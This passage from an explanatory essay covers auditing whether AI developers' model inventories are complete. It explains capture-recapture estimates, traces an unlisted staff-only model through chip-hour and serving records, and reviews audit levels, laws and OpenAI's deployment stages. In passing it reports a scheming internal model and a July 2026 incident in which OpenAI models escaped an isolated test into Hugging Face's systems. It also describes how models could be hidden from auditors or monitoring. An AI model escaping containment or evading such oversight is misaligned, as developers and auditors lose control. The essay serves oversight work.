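The US Bureau of Justice Statistics ran into both problems when it tested its register of deaths during arrests. *Assessment of Coverage in the Arrest-Related Deaths Program* (Banks, Couzens and Planty, 2015) compared the register with an FBI list. Over eight years, the register had 3,620 killings by police and the FBI list had 3,385, with 1,681 on both. The paper estimated a total of at least 7,427, so the register held about half. But the lists weren't independent, because some state officials who supplied the register relied on the same reporting channels as the FBI list.

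Lum and Ball (2015), in *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence*, redid the estimate using the dependence they had measured between lists of killings in five other countries, and got a total of about 10,000. Banks and colleagues also published an upper estimate, 9,937, for a different reason. Their lower estimate assumed that police agencies that hadn't reported had no deaths, while the upper one assumed that those agencies had deaths at a similar rate to the others. A partnerships team that runs models on its own servers is much like a non-reporting agency.

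An auditor can try a correction like Lum and Ball's on Heron's records. It uses the odds ratio, which here is the odds that a listed release was billed divided by the odds that an unlisted one was. The ratio is 1 if the records are independent, and the auditor multiplies the estimated number of missing releases by it. Lum and Ball's total implies a ratio of about 2.4, which would mean that two or three releases are missing from both of Heron's records. If the true total is 60, the ratio is 11. The auditor has no good reason to borrow a figure from police killings, and there seems to be no published figure for AI developers' records, so the auditor can only try several values. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) proposes a formal version of this, in which the analyst limits the dependence and reports the range of totals that the limit allows.

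### What a third record adds

With two records, the auditor can't see any releases that both omit. A third record may contain some of them, which lets the auditor check whether the first two are independent. Suppose Heron's developer really made 60 releases, and a reseller's statements name 30 of them.

| Where else the release appears | In the reseller's statements | Not in them |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory and billing data | 18 | 18 |
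| Inventory only | 2 | 2 |
| Billing data only | 5 | 4 |
| Neither | 5 | Unknown |

The auditor can now make three estimates of the total number of releases. The inventory and billing data still give 50, but the inventory and the reseller's statements give 40 × 30 / 20 = 60, and the billing data and the statements give 45 × 30 / 23, or about 59. The lower estimate of 50 suggests that the inventory and billing data overlap for some reason other than chance.

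One remedy is to merge the two dependent records and compare the result with the third. The merged list has 49 releases and the reseller's statements have 30, with 25 in both, so the estimated total is 49 × 30 / 25, or about 59. The three records together contain 54 releases, so by this estimate they all miss about five. The 95% range for the total is 54 to 70, so the records could together be complete or lack as many as 16 releases.

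*Bayesian estimation of a cancer population by capture-recapture with individual capture heterogeneity* used this remedy on three lists of breast cancer cases. Comparing the lists in pairs gave estimates of 958, 814 and 766 cases. The two lists that gave the highest estimate overlapped less than chance would predict, with an odds ratio of 0.52, and merging them gave an estimate of about 803. The estimate for an AI developer could also be too high if its records overlap too little, for example because one covers mainly direct customers and the other mainly resellers.

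Researchers often use only two lists. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends at least three, but found only one study that had used that many.

#### Three records still need an assumption

Statisticians can also fit a model that allows for dependence between every pair of records, instead of merging records. They still have to assume that the dependence between two records is the same for releases in the third record as for releases outside it. For the table above, this model gives an estimate of four missing releases instead of five.

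Models that fit the same records equally well can give very different totals. Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, studied 192,551 people in England whom treatment, arrest or probation records identified as problem drug users. Four models fitted the counts perfectly but gave totals of about 288,000, 373,000, 404,000 and 927,000. The usual rule for choosing a model would have selected the one that gave 927,000, a total that experts considered infeasible.

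Jones and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to referrals, such as a court putting an arrested person on probation. They compare this to setting aside some fish from the first net and counting them again in the second. The same problem arises if a billing team creates a price code whenever a release appears on the inventory. Jones and colleagues advise recording where each entry came from and when it appeared, so that analysts can remove referred entries before making an estimate. An auditor could do this using the creation times in a developer's systems.

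In *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) argue that every estimate of how many items all the lists miss depends on an assumption the data can't test. They argue that analysts should give no estimate if they can't justify such an assumption from what they know about the lists.

### Have auditors used it?

In accounting, *Use of Capture-Recapture Estimation in Property Audits* (Kristek, 2002) explores applying capture-recapture to property that an organisation buys but doesn't record in its books. Software engineers have several reviewers look for defects, use the method to estimate how many remain, and then decide whether to inspect again, as *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* describes. No one appears to have published a case of using capture-recapture to test a list of AI model releases.

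The nearest example in AI is Theodoro's *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (November 2026). Theodoro replayed AI agents' recorded sessions on a test system and shut down the relays that carried two sets of logs, so both sets lost records in the same outage. A third record showed what the agents' actions had changed by the end of each run. Theodoro merged the two sets of logs and compared them with the third record to get a 95% range for the number of actions. That range contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs, or 269 of 300 if the runs excluded for technical faults count as failures.

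Without the end state, the range contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs, and the estimate was on average 54 too low in runs of 316 to 353 actions. The end state helped as a third record because the outages didn't affect it. This suggests that, for a release inventory, a reseller's statements would be a better third record than another database filled in from the launch form.

Theodoro also simulated what happens when logs lose more of the actions that the end state can't show. When those losses were a fifth higher, only about 19% of the ranges contained the true number, and nothing in the output revealed the problem. A narrow range doesn't show that the assumptions hold, so an auditor has to judge the method by finding out how each record gets its entries.

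### When is it worth computing?

The calculation takes minutes once the matching is done, and the main risk is that someone will trust a wrong estimate. It seems worth doing when the auditor has at least three records, knows that different events trigger them, and has resolved the unmatched items. An estimate well above the number of releases seen so far is a good reason to keep looking. An estimate close to that number is much weaker evidence that few releases are missing, because shared sources and bypassed systems both lower the estimate.

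Theodoro recommends the method only when no trusted counter assigns a number to every action. An auditor should likewise first check for gaps in a registry's version numbers or unexplained tokens in a control total. Either can reveal an omission without any assumption about independence.

Unlike an estimate, a search also produces the names of missing releases. The auditor can't ask for the sign-off on a release known only as the difference between 49 and 50. After the Bureau of Justice Statistics began using web searches to find deaths missing from its register, the register received 689 reports of killings by police in 2011, compared with an annual average of 406 before the searches.

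Heron's records show that an estimate can be too low. After following up the unmatched items, the auditor had identified 39 genuine releases on the inventory and 43 in the billing data, with 38 in both, or 44 in all. The formula gives an estimated total of 39 × 43 / 38, or 44.1, which implies that almost nothing was missing. But the partnerships team's servers had run two more previews that were in neither record.

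## Can the test find internal or concealed models?

Outside companies had used the two previews missing from both of Heron's records, and any of those companies could have told the auditor about them. A model that only the developer's staff use is harder to find, because almost every record that could reveal it is inside the company. It has no launch post or customer bills, and the public API catalogue doesn't list it.

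Such a model can still do harm. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment, warns that a developer could unknowingly hand its AI research to a model that is scheming against it. In July 2026, OpenAI models got out of an isolated test and into Hugging Face's systems. A research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release was mainly responsible, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

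Developers occasionally mention internal models in public. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an unreleased model in limited use by staff. The company had mentioned the model about two months earlier, when it announced a mathematical result, and an auditor could have followed up on that announcement by asking to see the approval for staff use. OpenAI later paused staff access to the model and then restored it, but a public catalogue would show neither change. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on internal deployment, but developers normally publish a system card only when they release the model.

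### Internal records that can stand in for public ones

| Record | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compute allocation | Which team had how many chips, and when | Which model ran on them |
| Serving logs | The weights file a server loaded, and who sent requests | Servers outside the logging system |
| Access permissions | Which staff could use a model, and which company systems the model could reach | Whether anyone used it |
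| Internal cost charges | Which department paid for the use, and from which month | Use that is free to staff |
| Approvals for staff use | Who approved a model, for whom and when | Any model that skipped approval |

Compute allocation records are a better starting point than the approvals log, because a model can't run without chips, whether or not anyone has reviewed it. Like the log of release sign-offs, the approvals log can miss a model that no one reviewed.

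OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that could serve as such a record. It tracks every research workload in which a model produces output, including sampling for training and evaluation, and can halt that output within 35 seconds. OpenAI could not use the system to halt a workload missing from it, so the company has its own reason to keep the record complete. But Control Room covers only research infrastructure, so an auditor would probably need a separate log for models that staff use in everyday tools.

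Permission logging also varies. OpenAI's governance framework restricts the parameters of unreleased models to authorised staff, but says only that grants of access "may be monitored and logged". An auditor should confirm that logging was on all year before treating an empty log as evidence that nobody got access.

### Tracing a staff-only model

In the first audit of Heron's developer, the auditor set aside a snapshot that only staff had used, because it was outside the agreed scope. Suppose the next year's contract covers staff use, and the auditor starts with the computing cluster. The developer's 12,000 AI chips provide 8.064 million chip-hours in February.

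| Use in February | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Training and experiments | 5,200,000 |
| Serving listed models to customers | 2,300,000 |
| Serving listed models to staff | 300,000 |
| Idle or under repair | 221,000 |
| Serving a model that isn't on the inventory | 43,000 |

The last row is about 0.5% of the total, or 64 chips running all month. The serving log shows that all 64 loaded the same weights file, under the name night-heron. In the model registry, the file's hash matches version 31, which an engineer had labelled "experimental".

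According to the access records, twelve researchers could use the model in an isolated environment from 1 February. On 9 February, an administrator gave access to 640 engineers and let the model read the company's source code. The engineering department's internal charges for the model began that week.

The auditor finds no entry for the 9 February event in the inventory. The approvals log has a ticket for the twelve researchers but none for the engineers, so the developer both left the event out of the inventory and skipped the review.

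The trace depended on an honest label. If someone had recorded those 64 chips as "training and experiments", they would have made up less than 1% of that row. The label might not have looked wrong, because some kinds of training involve running a model to produce large numbers of answers.

### OpenAI's stages before release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. 日本時事新聞 reports that the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage.

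During research, OpenAI runs a model in isolated environments with no internet connection. Internal deployment begins when staff use the model outside that isolation for real work, for example in a staff version of ChatGPT. The model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. Before internal deployment, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around restrictions and how easy it is to monitor. Before external deployment, it runs more evaluations and, for its most capable models, adds testing by outside organisations.

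This policy gives an auditor two populations to test: models that moved into staff use and models that moved from there to customers. The boundary is also clearer than a user count would be. If Heron's developer had the same policy, night-heron would have needed a review on 9 February because it left its isolated environment, even if only the original twelve researchers had kept using it.

The auditor shouldn't treat the minutes of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, as a complete list of these moves, because the group may not check every one. 日本時事新聞 reports only that the group may check decisions at each stage.

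OpenAI also says that it monitors all internal use in which a model has tools. Because the claim covers every such session, an auditor can test it by taking sessions from the serving logs and checking whether each appears in the monitoring system.

Even a complete inventory of staff and customer deployments could omit the research model behind the July break-in, because it acted during an evaluation. To cover such models, the auditor would also need a list of training runs. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and feedback. Those documents could supply the list, but OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration and is still working on the framework.

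### What the law requires on internal use

California's SB 53 does not require release reports for models used only by a developer's staff. Large developers must still explain in their published frameworks how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set.

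An auditor can ask the developer for copies of these summaries and check that every model they mention is on the inventory. The state has its own copy, so the developer can't secretly edit an old one. But a model that nobody assessed needs no summary, and one summary could cover all internal use without naming a snapshot.

The public can't make this comparison, because the summaries are exempt from California's public records law. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes an approach in which companies disclose evidence and government bodies verify it. The state may be the only outsider that has any evidence about internal use to verify.

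The act also protects employees who work on these risks when they report a serious danger. Such a report can reveal a model that skipped every review, because it depends on a person noticing a problem. But these reports are also confidential, and an employee has no reason to file one about a missing inventory entry that seems harmless.

OpenAI's governance framework applies to models it has deployed externally and "in some cases internally", where the concern is that a model might circumvent oversight. For a covered model, OpenAI records why it considers the risks acceptable and what might change that judgment. It also decides at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. Both practices should leave dated documents, but a model used only by staff may fall outside the framework.

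The EU's rules for general-purpose AI mainly apply to models that a company places on the European market. The AI Act's introductory text excludes models used only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. It is debatable whether a model that writes most of a product's code is "essential" to it.

Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, a developer's report on a model should describe the versions in use and any use of the model to develop or evaluate other models. The report could reveal an internal version of a public model, though probably not a model that never goes on sale. The AI Act also requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 training operations. The notification creates a dated outside record, possibly before launch, but it isn't clear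 that the duty covers a model the developer never intends to sell.

### Four levels of assurance

Nobody at Heron's developer tried to hide night-heron. Someone who wanted to hide it could have given it a listed model's name, labelled its chips as being used for training, or run it from a cloud account that the auditor didn't know about.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of outside audit for leading AI developers. It describes its cost estimates as very uncertain.

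| Level | Access | Duration | Estimated cost | Hidden models and training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Several versions of one system through an API, and the company's written statements | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Can't detect them |
| 2, moderate | Partial access to the workings of key systems, compute allocation records, samples of logs, staff interviews | Months at least | $1 million or more | Can't detect them |
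| 3, high | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Can detect major training runs, given adequate compute accounting |
| 4, very high | Logs that reveal tampering, checks on the hardware, unannounced inspections | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Can detect even fairly small training runs and serving jobs |

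They recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. By their own account, then, audits at these levels would not detect a hidden model. In January 2026, they thought level 3 might be ready by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

They also warn against what they call portfolio blindness, in which an audit finds a company's flagship product well controlled but misses a riskier system. Their examples of such systems include internal research models, previews for partners and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. An auditor who chooses what to examine from the developer's own inventory could easily make this mistake.

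### What reconciliation adds at each level

Any auditor can query a public catalogue or read a reseller's price list, and either might contain a model that the developer didn't mention. The claim that a level 1 audit can't detect undisclosed systems is therefore slightly too pessimistic, but it seems right for a staff-only model, because the auditor sees only one system and largely takes the company's word for the rest.

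Reconciliation probably adds the most at level 2. The auditor who found night-heron began with compute allocation records, which level 2 provides. But a sample of logs might not have included those 64 chips, so the contract should give the auditor complete serving and access records for at least part of the year. With those, a level 2 audit could find models the developer carelessly left out. Brundage and colleagues say that the lower levels can detect errors but are less likely to detect fraud.

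The auditor could also interview randomly chosen employees with little extra effort, asking which models they have used this year and comparing the answers with the inventory. If 640 of the developer's 2,000 employees used night-heron, ten interviews would include at least one user about 98% of the time. If only the twelve researchers used it, ten interviews would miss them all about 94% of the time. Interviews also depend on employees answering honestly.

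Level 2 is weak against concealment because the developer writes the records. If the developer rents its chips, an auditor can get some independent evidence from the cloud company's invoices, which show how many hours the developer paid for. The developer then can't easily understate the total, but it still decides how to label each hour.

The claim for level 3 depends on what counts as "adequate" compute accounting. Compute accounting means tracking computing power to check that the developer used it as described. A developer running 100,000 chips all year would have 876 million chip-hours. If each chip performed about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a plausible rate for Nvidia's H100 during training, the total would be about 1.26 × 10^27 operations.

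| Hidden activity | Share of the year's chip-hours |
|---|---|
| A training run of 10^26 operations, California's threshold | 7.9% |
| A training run of 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold | 0.8% |
| Serving a model on 64 chips all year | 0.06% |
| Retraining a snapshot to refuse less, using 1,000 chip-hours | 0.0001% |

If the auditor can account for 98% of the chip-hours, the remaining 2% would be too little for a hidden run at California's threshold but enough for two at the EU's. The claim therefore holds for major runs if the accounting is precise enough to rule out a hidden run at the agreed threshold.

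A developer could disclose every training run, then remove the safeguards from one snapshot and give it to a small team. No realistic compute total would reveal that release. A level 3 auditor could still find the snapshot by comparing the hashes of the weights files on the servers with those in the inventory, because this level includes continuous monitoring of deployments. The search would fail if the team used servers that the monitoring didn't cover, or if someone had tampered with the monitoring. Brundage and colleagues say that level 3 can't detect extremely sophisticated deception of that kind.

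Level 4 counters tampering by using logs that reveal edits, inspections at short notice, and rewards for employees who report unaccounted-for computing power. The auditor could then check the inventory against records that the developer can't secretly change. According to the paper, this level is infeasible today. Even at this level, a completely new method of evasion might succeed.

### The case against wider access

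Developers have good reasons to limit what auditors see. Giving an auditor access to weights, training data or security documents gives spies another person to steal them from. *Frontier AI Auditing* says that at least two leading AI companies have already had research-related intellectual property stolen. An auditor who works for several developers could also carry information between them. Privacy law, trade secrets and export controls may further restrict what a developer can share.

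Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors and potential buyers under strict terms. An AI auditor could work at the developer's offices on monitored devices. Each team member would see only part of the material and face penalties for leaking it. They also point to software for evaluations that protect both sides' secrets. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this software on secure chips, but so far only with small systems outside production.

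The reply is more convincing for reconciliation than for full access to the models. To match lists, an auditor needs names, dates, hashes and chip-hours, but not the weights or the text of anyone's requests. A competitor could still use chip-hours by project to work out which projects a developer was prioritizing, so the auditor might be allowed to see those figures only on site.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a record that would expose very little. Before staff could use a covered model for anything except safety testing, the developer would file a hash of its weights with an auditor and wait a fixed number of days, starting at ten. The auditor could later compare the filed hashes with those of the files that servers had loaded. The developer couldn't alter the auditor's copy, but it could fail to file a hash. It would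 also make the first judgment about whether a model was capable enough to be covered, though annawang suggests a penalty for getting this wrong.

Because the higher levels cost more, Brundage and colleagues would reserve them for cases where the risks are greater or the temptation to cut corners is stronger. They expect automation to bring costs down, although auditors may spend the savings on more testing. They say that auditors should draw a negative conclusion when a developer refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. Developers would then have less to gain from refusing, but an auditor has to know that a record exists before asking for it.

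### Embedded assessments

Heads of leading AI companies have since committed to hosting embedded assessments, according to GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026. In these assessments, outside evaluators would get access to internal systems, staff and documents, much as employees do. GovAI recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least quarterly.

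OpenAI announced a pilot of embedded assessments on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Its protocols include a secure on-site environment, discussions with employees and a process for resolving disputes. This is much broader access than testing one model through an API, but it is too early to say whether it amounts to level 2 or more.

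OpenAI says the pilot is meant to evaluate model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. GovAI's three similar priorities are the monitoring of internal AI agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, and model alignment. Neither names checking the list of internal models for completeness as a separate aim, but an assessor needs a complete list to confirm that monitoring covers every model. Assessors already working inside the company could build one from the serving logs.
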